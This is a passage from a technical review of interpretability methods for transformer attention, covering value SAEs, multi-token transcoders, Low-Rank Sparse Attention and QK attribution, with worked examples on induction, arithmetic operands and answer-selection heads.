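So far, each dictionary has covered only one layer. To look across layers, Jermyn and colleagues used attention value SAEs, which reconstruct the heads' value vectors, $v_j^h = W_V^h x_j$, concatenated into one vector. Kissane and colleagues also trained their autoencoders on value vectors, but only after attention had summed them across positions. A value SAE is applied before that sum, so it describes the information that heads could carry away from a token.

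The researchers trained one value SAE on layer 4, another on layer 10 and a third on both layers together. They chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads. Across a wide range of settings, the joint dictionary had about half the summed L0 of the two separate dictionaries at equal error, or an error about 0.3 lower at equal L0. For example, if the separate dictionaries used 20 and 30 features, the joint one would need about 25 to reach the same error.

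Jermyn and colleagues regard this as significant evidence that attention representations span layers. It does show that the two layers' value vectors have much in common, but both are linear functions of the residual stream at the same token, and the residual stream is a running sum. If an early layer writes that a token is a surname and this information stays in the stream, heads in layers 4 and 10 can both read it. The joint dictionary then needs one feature where the separate dictionaries need two. If every active feature persisted like this, L0 would fall by about half, even if the two layers used the information for unrelated purposes.

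To show that one attention unit spans both layers, a researcher would also need evidence about how the heads move information between positions. The heads in both layers might link the same positions by the same rule, or each layer might write part of an output that later layers use only as a whole. Value SAEs don't include attention patterns, so they can't distinguish these cases from a feature that simply persists from one layer to the next.

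The comparison also depends on how the errors were combined. Jermyn and colleagues added the normalised errors of the two separate dictionaries and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If a normalised error is the squared error divided by the variance of the data, as is common, and both layers have equal variance, the figure comparable to the joint dictionary's error is the average. Two errors of 0.4 would average 0.4, but their formula gives 0.57, which overstates the error by about 41%. If the reported gain of 0.3 is an absolute difference, part of it would normally remain after correction. For example, a combined error of 0.6 would become 0.42, still above the joint dictionary's 0.3. If the gain is a proportion, the factor of $\sqrt{2}$ alone could account for nearly all of it. With another normalisation, dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ may be correct.

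Jermyn and colleagues also used the two-layer dictionary to check the clustering result. A single-layer MTC might not clearly resolve a unit that spans layers, which could have hidden separate classes of narrow and broad units. Value SAEs have no learned head loadings, so the researchers used the length of each feature's decoder vector in each head instead. The group sizes again followed a power law.

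### From research note to working tool

MTCs could also simplify attribution graphs. A mixture of heads in one layer carries each feature, so a graph can record each head's share without a search through every possible chain of heads across several layers. Jermyn and colleagues considered a version that spans layers and could replace both the cross-layer transcoders and the attention-output autoencoders in these graphs.

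When Kamath and colleagues built graphs that include attention a few months later, they tried MTCs but did not adopt them. Even a replacement layer that reconstructs its own layer well adds some error to the residual stream, and these errors accumulated across layers until the terms for unexplained error dominated the graphs. The team instead trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which gave smaller errors but made the links through MLP layers nonlinear and possibly specific to one prompt.

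No one appears to have published an independent replication of the MTC experiments or openly released the trained dictionaries. The closest support from outside Anthropic comes from He and colleagues, who found units spread over several heads. They used a different method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which learns new attention patterns instead of mixing the model's own. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, also uses Lorsa for attention in its graphs of Qwen3-1.7B.

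## Replacing an attention layer with many sparse heads

Multi-token transcoders mix the attention patterns of the original heads, so they can show which heads carry a feature but not why those heads attend where they do. A replacement attention layer forms its own patterns. Researchers give it many more heads than the original layer and train it to produce the same output from the same input. If each new head has to be simple, it may represent a single attention unit, with its own rule and content. *Gated Attention Blocks*, the informal 2024 post on constructive and destructive interference between heads, describes an early attempt.

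### Anthropic's penalty on complex heads

Jermyn and colleagues tried a replacement layer before multi-token transcoders because it could have answered most of their questions about attention at once. They trained a wide layer to match the original layer's output, with a penalty that pushes each head towards low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on. A rank-one QK circuit compares one direction at the attending position with one at the attended position, and a rank-one OV circuit reads one direction and writes one. In some versions, they also encouraged sparse attention patterns.

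Of the many penalties they studied, one had all the theoretical properties they wanted. It uses the nuclear norm, written $\lVert W \rVert_*$, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. With $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ for the matrices of a head's two circuits, the penalty is

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^\beta, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

The lower limit on $\beta$ makes the penalty smaller when unrelated skip-trigrams are in separate heads. Suppose that each skip-trigram needs one singular value of 1 in each circuit. Two skip-trigrams in separate heads then have a penalty of 1 each, or 2 in total. A single head that implements both has a nuclear norm of 2 in each circuit, so its penalty is $4^\beta$. This is more than 2 whenever $\beta$ is above one half. At $\beta = 0.75$, it is 2.83.

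The upper limit on $\beta$ keeps an induction head from being split into several heads. Suppose a small induction head can match four different tokens and copy four different tokens, with four singular values of 1 in each circuit. At $\beta = 0.75$, its penalty is $16^{0.75} = 8$. Four heads that each match all four tokens but copy only one would have a total penalty of $4 \times 4^{0.75} = 11.3$, and sixteen heads, one for each combination of matched and copied tokens, would have a total penalty of 16. Jermyn and colleagues expect the penalty to favor the single head as long as matching and copying use mostly separate directions of the residual stream.

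Calculating singular values throughout training takes a lot of compute. The sum of the squared entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ takes little, and it can replace the nuclear norm of their product because the two have their minima in the same places. The same holds for ordinary numbers. Among pairs of positive numbers whose product is 9, 3 and 3 have the smallest sum of squares, 18, which is twice the product.

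Jermyn and colleagues saw promising signs in the trained layers. Some heads implemented specific skip-trigrams and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers thought poor optimisation was the most likely reason. They found it hard to run large numbers of heads efficiently, and they had no clear numerical measure for comparing the results of different loss functions and hyperparameters. They still believed the approach could probably work, though it would be "not easy", and moved on to experiments that each addressed one question.

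### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues removed most of these choices in Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). The method needs no penalty on complexity, because every head has an OV circuit of rank one by design and only a fixed number of heads can be active at each position. The steps below follow OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, documentation from the Fudan University team that developed the method:

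1. Each Lorsa head $k$ reads one direction $w_k$ at every position $j$, which gives a single number, $w_k \cdot x_j$.
2. The head belongs to a group $g$ that shares one set of query and key weights. These produce an attention pattern $A^g$ in the usual way, with a softmax.
3. The pattern moves the numbers to the receiving position $i$, where they add up to the head's activation: $$z^k_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^g_{ij}\,(w_k \cdot x_j)$$
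4. At each position, only the $K$ heads with the largest activations stay active. Each of them writes its own output direction $d_k$, multiplied by its activation.

With $S_i$ for the set of active heads at position $i$, the layer's output is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k \in S_i} z^k_i\, d_k$$

Training minimises the squared difference between this output and that of the original attention layer. He et al. scale every output direction to length one and move its original length into $w_k$, so the activation measures how much the head writes. They also set negative activations to zero, but this makes little difference because the largest activations are almost always positive.

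An MTC filters features at the source position before moving them, while Lorsa moves everything first and filters at the receiving position, after the contributions from different sources have been added together. Lorsa heads in different groups can write the same information under different rules, so Lorsa can also separate those rules, which an attention-output autoencoder can't do.

He and colleagues trained a replacement for every attention layer of two models, on 800 million tokens each:

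| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Training time per layer on one A100 processor | about 2 hours | about 24 hours |

By default, each group of Lorsa heads shares one QK circuit and has as many heads as a query has dimensions (64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B). A group in Pythia-160M has as many weights as one original head. Its query and key matrices are the same size as the original head's, and its 64 reading and writing directions are together as large as one value matrix and one output matrix. If all 64 heads stayed active, the group could copy an original head exactly. Twelve groups could then copy the whole layer, with 12 × 64 = 768 heads active at every token.

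The limit of 64 active heads rules this out and forces a description in which most heads are inactive. The new layer has about 500 times as many heads as the original but only eight times as many attention rules.

### How simple an attention rule can be

Lorsa heads share QK circuits because He and colleagues could not make these circuits small without losing accuracy. They tested smaller query and key dimensions in Pythia-160M while keeping the number of weights fixed at four times that of the original layer. At this size, halving the dimension from 64 to 32 would double the number of separate QK circuits from 48 to 96. The error rose sharply once the dimension fell below the original 64, for texts of both 256 and 1,024 tokens. Many small circuits should have done at least as well as fewer large ones if the original layer had too few heads for its attention units but each unit followed simple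 rules.

There is a second limit on the number of circuits. Groups of Lorsa heads can share QK weights with little loss, but performance drops sharply when the replacement layer has fewer QK circuits than the original layer has heads. Below either limit, the replacement layer could no longer copy the original even with every Lorsa head active.

One explanation is that some units need complex rules. He et al. suggest that induction may need many query and key directions because it has to match any token. Anthropic's penalty allowed for such cases by letting one induction head have a high rank in both circuits. Small QK circuits might also be harder to train, which would fit with Anthropic's difficulties.

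In a third test, He and colleagues compared three ways of setting the query and key weights. They measured the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the original output.

| Query and key weights | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| Start at random, then train | 11.3% |
| Start from the original heads, then train | 11.2% |
| Keep the original heads' weights throughout | 12.4% |

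The researchers conclude that training finds attention rules that the original weights do not contain. With the original weights in place, each Lorsa head can use the attention pattern of only one original head, much like a feature in a single-head MTC. This restriction increased the error by only about a tenth at the same number of active heads. The increase cannot be compared directly with the gap Jermyn and colleagues found for single-head MTCs, because they made their comparison at equal error.

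Sharing a QK circuit also limits how far one Lorsa head can be understood alone. All heads in a group use the same softmax, so attention to one head's match leaves less for the others. Suppose two heads in a group match the current token to different earlier positions with equally high scores. Each position gets about half of the attention weight, so each head's output is about half as large as it would be alone. That may be too small to keep the head among the 64 active ones. He and colleagues report clear patterns in the heads they inspected, but they consider the sharing a significant limitation.

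The groups can be much larger. An example configuration from OpenMOSS for Qwen3-1.7B uses 65,536 Lorsa heads and 16 QK circuits, so 4,096 heads share each circuit. The original layer also has 16 heads, so the replacement has no more QK circuits than the layer it replaces and can separate Lorsa heads mainly by what they carry. The documentation suggests starting with more QK circuits and describes using fewer as a way to reduce the number of weights.

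### An induction head for "you"

Each Lorsa head writes only one direction, so a broad function such as induction has to be split across many heads. For example, He et al. describe a head that performs induction for the word "you". In the text "I thank you and I thank", such a head would attend from the last token to "you" and make another "you" more likely.

Its activation splits exactly by source position, since it is a sum over positions. He and colleagues call the individual terms the head's $z$ pattern. With invented numbers for the last token, the calculation might look like this:

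| Source | Attention weight | Value read | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| first "I" | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| "you" | 0.60 | 3.0 | 1.80 |
| the other four tokens together | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Activation | | | 1.82 |

The first token receives 30% of the attention but contributes nothing, because the head does not detect "you" there. The $z$ pattern is therefore much cleaner than the attention pattern. This helps when 64 heads share an attention pattern, since positions that matter only to some heads can contribute nothing to the others.

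The head for "you" draws on two heads of the original layer. Someone who studied either original head would see it copy many different words, and would find only part of the copying of "you" in each. To work out the shares, He and colleagues write each original head's output as a weighted sum of the Lorsa heads' outputs on the same token. Let $o_h$ be the output of original head $h$ and $u_k = z^k d_k$ that of Lorsa head $k$. The method finds coefficients $c_{hk}$ such that

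$$o_h \approx \sum_k c_{hk}\, u_k$$

Adding this up over all original heads gives

$$\sum_h o_h \approx \sum_k \Big(\sum_h c_{hk}\Big)\, u_k$$

Since the Lorsa outputs $u_k$ also add up to roughly the same total, the coefficients for each Lorsa head must sum to about one. They can then serve as the shares of the original heads. For example, the shares might be as follows for the "you" head and a second Lorsa head:

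| | "you" head | Second Lorsa head |
|---|---|---|
| Original head A | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Original head B | 0.40 | 0.05 |

### How many original heads lie behind each unit

He and colleagues calculated these shares for all Lorsa heads of Pythia-160M, averaged over more than a million tokens. For each Lorsa head, they counted how many original heads it takes to exceed 90% of the total. In the example above, the "you" head needs two original heads and the second Lorsa head needs one. Across the model, the results were roughly:

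| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/4 |
| Three | 1/8 |
| More than three | 1/8 |

Under the appendix's definition, about half of Lorsa heads therefore span several original heads. The main text gives a figure of about 25%, which cannot be right under the same definition, though He and colleagues appear to have kept it in the version for the 2026 ICLR conference. About a quarter of Lorsa heads need exactly two original heads and about a quarter need three or more, so the lower figure may refer to one of these groups. It could also come from a less strict threshold. A Lorsa head with shares of 88% and 12% spans two original heads at a threshold of 90% but only one at 85%.

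The proportions showed no clear trend from layer to layer, and they depend on the dictionary as well as the model. Training compares only the summed output, so the replacement layer isn't trained on which original head produced which part of it. Like an autoencoder, it could combine two separate pieces of information into one Lorsa head if they usually occur together. This is less likely if the Lorsa head has a clear meaning, but a clear meaning doesn't show whether the original heads share the unit because there are too few of them.

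The number of Lorsa heads doesn't measure the number of attention units, because the researchers chose it in advance, many of the heads never activate, and many of the rest may all perform induction.

Heads can share a behaviour unevenly. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160M, He and colleagues scored every head's contribution to induction using path patching, which measures a head's effect by changing what it passes along chosen routes. Head 0 in layer 5 scored 4.00, and the next highest score was 0.89, for a head in layer 4. Two more of the five heads they single out are in layer 5, with scores of 0.62 and 0.48. A Lorsa layer can combine the three heads in layer 5 but cannot include the one in layer 4, because each replacement layer covers only its own part of the model. He and colleagues suggest a version that spans several layers, which would fit with Anthropic's evidence that layers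 share representations.

### The numbers in "36 + 62 ="

In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found a family of heads that fetch the numbers in a calculation. They ran each head on all 10,000 sums "a + b =" with two numbers below 100, and plotted where it was active. Six of the heads active on "36 + 62 =" respond to the following properties:

| Layer | Lorsa head is active when |
|---|---|
| 16 | the first number is between 27 and 43 |
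| 16 | the first number ends in 4, 5 or 6 |
| 16 | the first number ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 15 | the second number ends in 2 |
| 15 | the second number is between 55 and 99 |
| 15 | the second number is between 38 and 63 |

These heads identify a number only in combination. Only 36 meets the first three conditions, because the two conditions on the last digit leave 6, and the range then leaves 36. Only 62 meets the other three. The real activations are less clear-cut than yes or no, but they show how later layers could receive both numbers exactly from several overlapping conditions. He et al. note that earlier work on individual neurons found similar collections of unrelated rules, and that features from attention autoencoders follow much the same rules.

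The conditions that activate a head change with the operation. The head for second numbers that end in 2 is active in subtraction when the smaller of the two numbers ends in 2. In multiplication it is active when the second number is 2 or 12, and in division only when the second number is 2. Some other heads are inactive in addition and subtraction. One of them is active in multiplication when the second number is 3, 6, 30 or 60, and in division when it is around 3 or 30.

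He and colleagues describe the family as arithmetic-specific, which may be too narrow. The head for second operands ending in 4 also responds strongly to a sentence about a football team's "4-4-2 formation". A more general description, such as fetching a number with a 4 in it, might cover both uses. The operand plots contain only arithmetic, so they can't show which description is right.

Other Lorsa heads correspond to known types of head, including successor heads, which continue sequences such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", and heads that attend to the first token when nothing else matches. In Llama-3.1-8B, some heads attend to words on a single topic, such as the presidency, alcohol addiction or terms of service, from every later token in the sentence. He et al. hypothesize that these heads keep the topic available and so make related words more likely.

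The conference version adds subtoken induction heads, which He and colleagues regard as a new type. Ordinary induction matches whole tokens, so it fails when the tokenizer splits a repeated word differently. For example, "Marion" may be one token with a space before it but two tokens, "M" and "arion", elsewhere. A subtoken induction head attends from "M" back to "Marion" and predicts "arion", which requires the model to have information about the letters inside a token.

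### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

To test whether Lorsa heads are easier to understand than autoencoder features, He and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o explain both. For each head or feature, GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence description based on the eight texts with the highest activations. It then used only that description to predict the activations on four texts with high activations and four random ones. A good description leads to accurate predictions. The researchers repeated the procedure for the source positions, where GPT-4o predicted which earlier tokens contributed.

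With samples of 100 heads and 100 features from Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly better in 6 comparisons and significantly worse in 3, with 15 ties. At the 5% threshold, about one of the 24 comparisons would be significant by chance if the methods were equal. The results support the claim that the two are about equally interpretable on this test, though a tie means only that samples of this size showed no clear difference. Scores fell in the deeper layers, either because the heads there have more meanings or because the test handles long-range dependencies badly.

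Lorsa reconstructs attention outputs less accurately than an autoencoder of the same size. He et al. call this reasonable, because an autoencoder receives the vector it must reproduce, whereas Lorsa must predict that vector from the layer's input. Evidence from MLP layers suggests that predicting from the input is not always a disadvantage. Shi et al. describe one study where transcoders, which also predict a layer's output from its input, matched or beat autoencoders in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, and another where they did strictly worse in six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

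Lorsa and autoencoders tend to reconstruct the same layers and tokens badly, and their errors point in similar directions. He et al. suspect a common cause, such as very rare features or parts of the output that are not sparse.

Superposition could also cause errors, because it produces interference that the replacement has to reproduce. When only unit 1 was active in the five-unit model, the two heads produced $(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$ before the ReLU. A replacement head that wrote the correct output, $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, would leave 1.5 of that vector's squared length of 2.5 unexplained. Training would reduce this error by turning the head's output direction towards the full vector, which would make the interference part of the learned unit. The heads could therefore have a low error without matching the clean units. Interference that varies with other information at the source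 would need additional heads or remain as error.

Unlike an autoencoder, Lorsa also learns an attention rule for each piece of output. He et al. report that Lorsa is better for tracing circuits, especially where several original heads produce a feature together.

### Inactive heads and a better starting point

Most of the heads in He and colleagues' replacement layers never became active, despite an extensive search for better training settings. They had the same problem with attention autoencoders. Wang and colleagues trace it to the low effective rank of attention outputs and adapted their initialisation method to Lorsa:

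1. They divide the Lorsa heads into as many groups as the original layer has heads, and assign each group to one original head.
2. The group's query and key weights start as those of the original head.
3. Its reading and writing directions start inside the subspaces where that head's inputs and outputs vary most.

With 32,768 Lorsa heads, initializing from the original attention weights greatly reduced the number of dead heads and lowered the reconstruction error at equal sparsity. It also worked better than adding a loss term against dead heads, and replacing the original layer degraded the model's predictions less. OpenMOSS now recommends this initialization.

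Most of the improvement probably comes from the third step, because He and colleagues found that the second step alone barely changed the error.

The new initialisation might lower the number of units that appear to span several heads. Each group of Lorsa heads begins as a version of one original head, and training may leave many of them close to where they started. To check this, researchers would need to train the same layer from both initialisations and compare the counts.

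### Replacing every layer

Replacing both the attention and MLP layers would let researchers use an attribution graph to trace information through the whole model. He et al. tried this on a two-layer transformer, using Lorsa for attention and transcoders for the MLPs. They traced induction through the sparse heads and features, including the match between query and key. The model was too limited to show much else. In the larger models, early attempts to find Lorsa heads that depend on each other through their queries or keys failed.

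OpenMOSS later applied the idea to Qwen3-1.7B and called the result a complete replacement model. It adds attention to the kind of replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues use for attribution graphs. Each layer has about 16,000 Lorsa heads, of which 64 are active at a time. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users create graphs with the model that show both Lorsa heads and transcoder features. The release dates from April 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page.

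One of the graphs is a new version of a well-known example in which a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to combine information from several positions. With Lorsa, the links between positions pass through particular sparse heads, and a user can look at other texts where each head is active.

The sizes are weak evidence of how well the complete model works. A complete replacement model replaces two parts of every layer, so errors could build up from layer to layer, as they did when Kamath and colleagues tried MTCs. Agreement with the original on one prompt cannot rule this out. Shi and colleagues point out that a transcoder-based replacement matches the original exactly on a fixed prompt because error terms make up for everything the transcoders miss. The useful measure is how much of a graph runs through interpretable parts instead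 of error terms, and Neuronpedia's announcement doesn't give this figure for Qwen3-1.7B.

The complete model also inherits Lorsa's restriction to one layer at a time. If heads in layers 10 and 11 share a unit, the graph will contain at least two Lorsa heads for it, and nothing marks them as parts of the same unit.

For each Lorsa head in a graph, Neuronpedia also lists the features that contributed most to the head's attention score. Some are single features on the query or key side, and others are pairs, with one feature at the attending position and one at the attended position.

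## Explaining why heads attend where they do

Such lists are possible because an attention score, before the softmax, is linear in the vector at each of its two positions. Writing both vectors as sums of dictionary features therefore turns the score into a sum over pairs of features. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. They apply it to the original heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku to explain why a head attended to one position and not another, which attribution graphs leave out.

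### A score as a sum over pairs of features

For a receiving position $i$ and an attended position $j$, let $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK}$ is the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream gives

$$x_i = \sum_f a_{f,i}\, d_f + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $b$ is a bias that is the same at every position and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part that the dictionary misses. Substituting this on both sides and multiplying out gives

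$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_{f,i}\,a_{g,j}\; d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g + \sum_f a_{f,i}\, d_f^\top W_{QK}(b+\varepsilon_j) + \sum_g a_{g,j}\,(b+\varepsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}\, d_g + (b+\varepsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}(b+\varepsilon_j)$$

The number $d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g$ depends only on the head's weights and the two feature directions, while the strengths depend on the text. If the model normalises the residual stream before it enters the head, Kamath and colleagues first pass the feature directions through a linear approximation of the normalisation.

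For example, suppose the second "Harry" has the features "current token is Harry" with strength 2 and "first name" with strength 1. The earlier "Potter" has the features "previous token was Harry" with strength 3 and "surname" with strength 2. If the head's weights give "current token is Harry" and "previous token was Harry" an interaction of 0.5, this pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. With invented numbers for the rest, the full grid is:

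| At "Harry" | "previous token was Harry" | "surname" | Bias | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "current token is Harry" | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| "first name" | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bias | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Error | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 5.0 |

The sum is 5, the score that gave "Potter" 97% of the attention in the first example. Most of that score comes from the induction match. The bias row shows a weaker tendency to attend to surnames regardless of the current token.

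The bias column has no effect on where this head attends. Its entries are the same for every attended position, and adding the same number to all the scores leaves the softmax unchanged. So the 0.3 it contributes to the score of 5 does not help explain why the head attends to "Potter".

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) groups the terms in a similar way, using a crosscoder as the dictionary. It splits each query and key into an average part and a position-specific part, then plots the pattern for each of the four combinations. The pattern for the average query and the position-specific keys shows which tokens the head favours regardless of the query. In the paper's example text, one pair of features interacts much more strongly than any other pair active at the same two positions. Other heads may be less simple. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 feature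 pairs, and a researcher who reads only the largest few may miss many small contributions that add up.

### Which heads carried a link

QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of positions, so a researcher first has to know which heads matter. Kamath and colleagues calculate this for every link in an attribution graph. Let $s$ be a feature at the earlier position $j$ and $t$ a feature one layer later at position $i$. The part of the link that passes through attention is

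$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\,\big(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

Each term is one head's loading. Suppose $a_s$ is 2 and $a_t$ is 1.5. Head A attends to the earlier position with weight 0.7, and its OV circuit maps one unit of the source direction to 0.3 units along the target direction, so its loading is 2 × 1.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63. For head B, the attention weight is 0.6 and the OV circuit's output along the target direction is 0.15 units, so its loading is 0.27. Head A therefore accounts for 70% of the link and head B for 30%. These loadings change with the attention weights on each prompt, whereas those in a multi-token transcoder are learned constants.

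The formula works only if the link crosses a single attention layer. Placing features at every layer, which Kamath and colleagues call checkpointing, splits a link across five layers into a chain of five links, each crossing one layer. In a model with 12 heads per layer, each chain requires computing 60 head loadings, compared with the 371,293 routes in the earlier example.

Attention-output autoencoders accumulated errors across layers just as multi-token transcoders did, so Kamath and colleagues use features from residual-stream autoencoders as the checkpoints. Links through MLP layers are then nonlinear, so they calculate these links from gradients. Gradients describe how the output responds to small changes around one prompt and may not hold for another. The graphs also get longer, because information that stays in the residual stream needs a new feature at every layer.

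### Induction on "Aunt Sally"

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", a small set of heads carries the name from its earlier position. The QK attributions for these heads combine two rules of thumb, looking for any name and looking for the name of an aunt or uncle.

The "Sally" token must therefore already contain the information that Sally is an aunt. Kamath and colleagues traced this information to heads that attend from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt". In these heads, query features for first names interact with key features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The heads have the same role as the previous-token head in the standard account of induction, but on this prompt their scores depend mainly on what the tokens mean.

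To test the explanation, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings on the link between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They then scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features of the "Sally" token, but only where these heads' QK circuits read them. The model stopped performing induction and predicted generic names for aunts. Since the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it, this result shows that the features affect where the heads attend.

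One head can apply several rules at once. When the model completes "Aunt Mary Sue ... Aunt Mary" with "Sue", the query feature "Mary" interacts with the key feature "token after Mary". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong contributions from the cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle".

A rank-one QK circuit can't produce this pattern. Such a circuit compares one query direction with one key direction, so every entry in the grid is a query number times a key number. If the two strong pairs contribute 3 and 2, the two cross terms must also multiply to 3 × 2 = 6. If the cross terms are instead close to zero, the head must make at least two separate comparisons. The researchers call even this a dramatic oversimplification, because they also saw other interactions, including a general bias towards names.

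Parallel interactions can differ in importance. The model completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big), using heads that respond to "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model predicted synonyms of "petit" instead. Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

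### Choosing the correct answer

The multiple-choice question about the end of World War II was one case where a graph with fixed attention patterns omitted the main step. The heads that carry "B" to the answer position depend on a "correct answer" feature at the tokens for option B. The query-side bias interacts with this feature, so these heads always tend to attend to correct answers. Query features that indicate an upcoming multiple-choice answer strengthen this tendency.

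Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the "correct answer" features on the key side and tracking how the model's answer changed. In one experiment, they weakened the features at option B. In two others, they also added them at option A or option C. They regard these experiments as validating the mechanism.

The "correct answer" feature seems to combine a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question itself, but error terms obscured the inputs from other positions. The attributions therefore explain how the model finds the option marked as correct, but only partly how it marks that option.

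### Heads for matches and mismatches

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when the stated colour was red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare that with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

The graph alone was misleading. A feature for plausible properties led to "Yes" and a feature for discordant statements led to "No", but both received their input from rather generic features at "banana". What differed was the set of heads that carried the links. Their QK attributions have opposite signs:

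| Features compared | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| yellow and banana | higher score | lower score |
| red and banana | lower score | higher score |

If the colour matches, the concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" and write a signal that the property is plausible. If it doesn't match, the discordance heads attend there and write a signal that the statement is wrong. The two groups can read similar information at the same position and still produce opposite answers, so the head loadings matter.

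On the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also help check sums. For "18+5=23", a query feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interacts with the feature for "5". Changing the second number to 6 reverses the effects on the two groups of heads.

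Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to change an answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that each concordance head may check a different aspect of a statement, and that all the checks must succeed. If so, the heads contribute to one decision without sharing an attention unit.

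### What a head does outside one prompt

A head that selects answers on one prompt may do something else on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues use QK attribution to look for rules that hold across many texts. One head they examined attends from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream". Its query feature responds to an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and its key feature responds to a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copies the line break as in literal induction, so the head differs from literal induction only in its matching rule.

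The researchers also returned to the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question, and principal component analysis of its queries, keys and outputs showed one continuous cloud rather than separate clusters. QK attributions were more helpful. In each of three examples (a multiple-choice question, a text with sentiment labels, and a dialogue between two speakers), key features marked some earlier content as relevant, and query features indicated that the model was about to produce matching content. The OV circuit then copied the marked content.

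The features differed in each case, though. The query feature for multiple choice never occurs with the key feature for sentiment. This could be one behaviour with many triggers, or many behaviours that happen to follow the same template.

Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that then pointed in a similar direction. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, although these are nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. They found the same pattern on the query side. But when they repeated this for the line-width head's behaviour on years, the closest features were all about years.

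Two key features that project to nearly the same direction receive nearly the same score from any query, which favours the view that the head has a single behaviour. The head would then treat a multiple-choice answer and a sentiment label alike, even though they rarely occur together. One could test this directly by inserting the sentiment feature into a multiple-choice prompt and seeing whether the head attends to it. Luger and colleagues remain unsure, partly because they have no description of the behaviour precise enough to check against every example.

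### A head that suppresses members of the same set

A different head in the same model mostly attends between places, with some people and team names. It attends from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head avoids attending between things that belong together.

One test used 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in the same country, when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's weights produce this pattern because, after subtracting the averages, a country's query vector has a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17,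 so the head's projections reverse the sign.

The foreign city can attract attention without a positive score. Suppose the four matching cities score −2 each and the foreign one scores 0. If the head attended only to these five tokens, the foreign city would get about 65% of the attention and the others about 9% each. The QK attribution for the link to the foreign city would be close to zero, because the link results from the negative scores at the other four positions.

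The rule is much harder to see in ordinary text. In one passage, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The largest contribution comes from an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and a Zambia feature on the key side. The token "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, but an earlier head had attended from it to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written the Zambia features at the position of "a".

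When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. That fits the suppression rule, but the drop to 0.27 suggests something about Ivory Coast or this passage also matters. The positive interaction between Ivory Coast and Zambia also goes beyond the city experiment, where unrelated countries and cities had a similarity close to zero. Luger and colleagues say they have isolated only part of what this head does with places.

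### Competition between positions and the effect of distance

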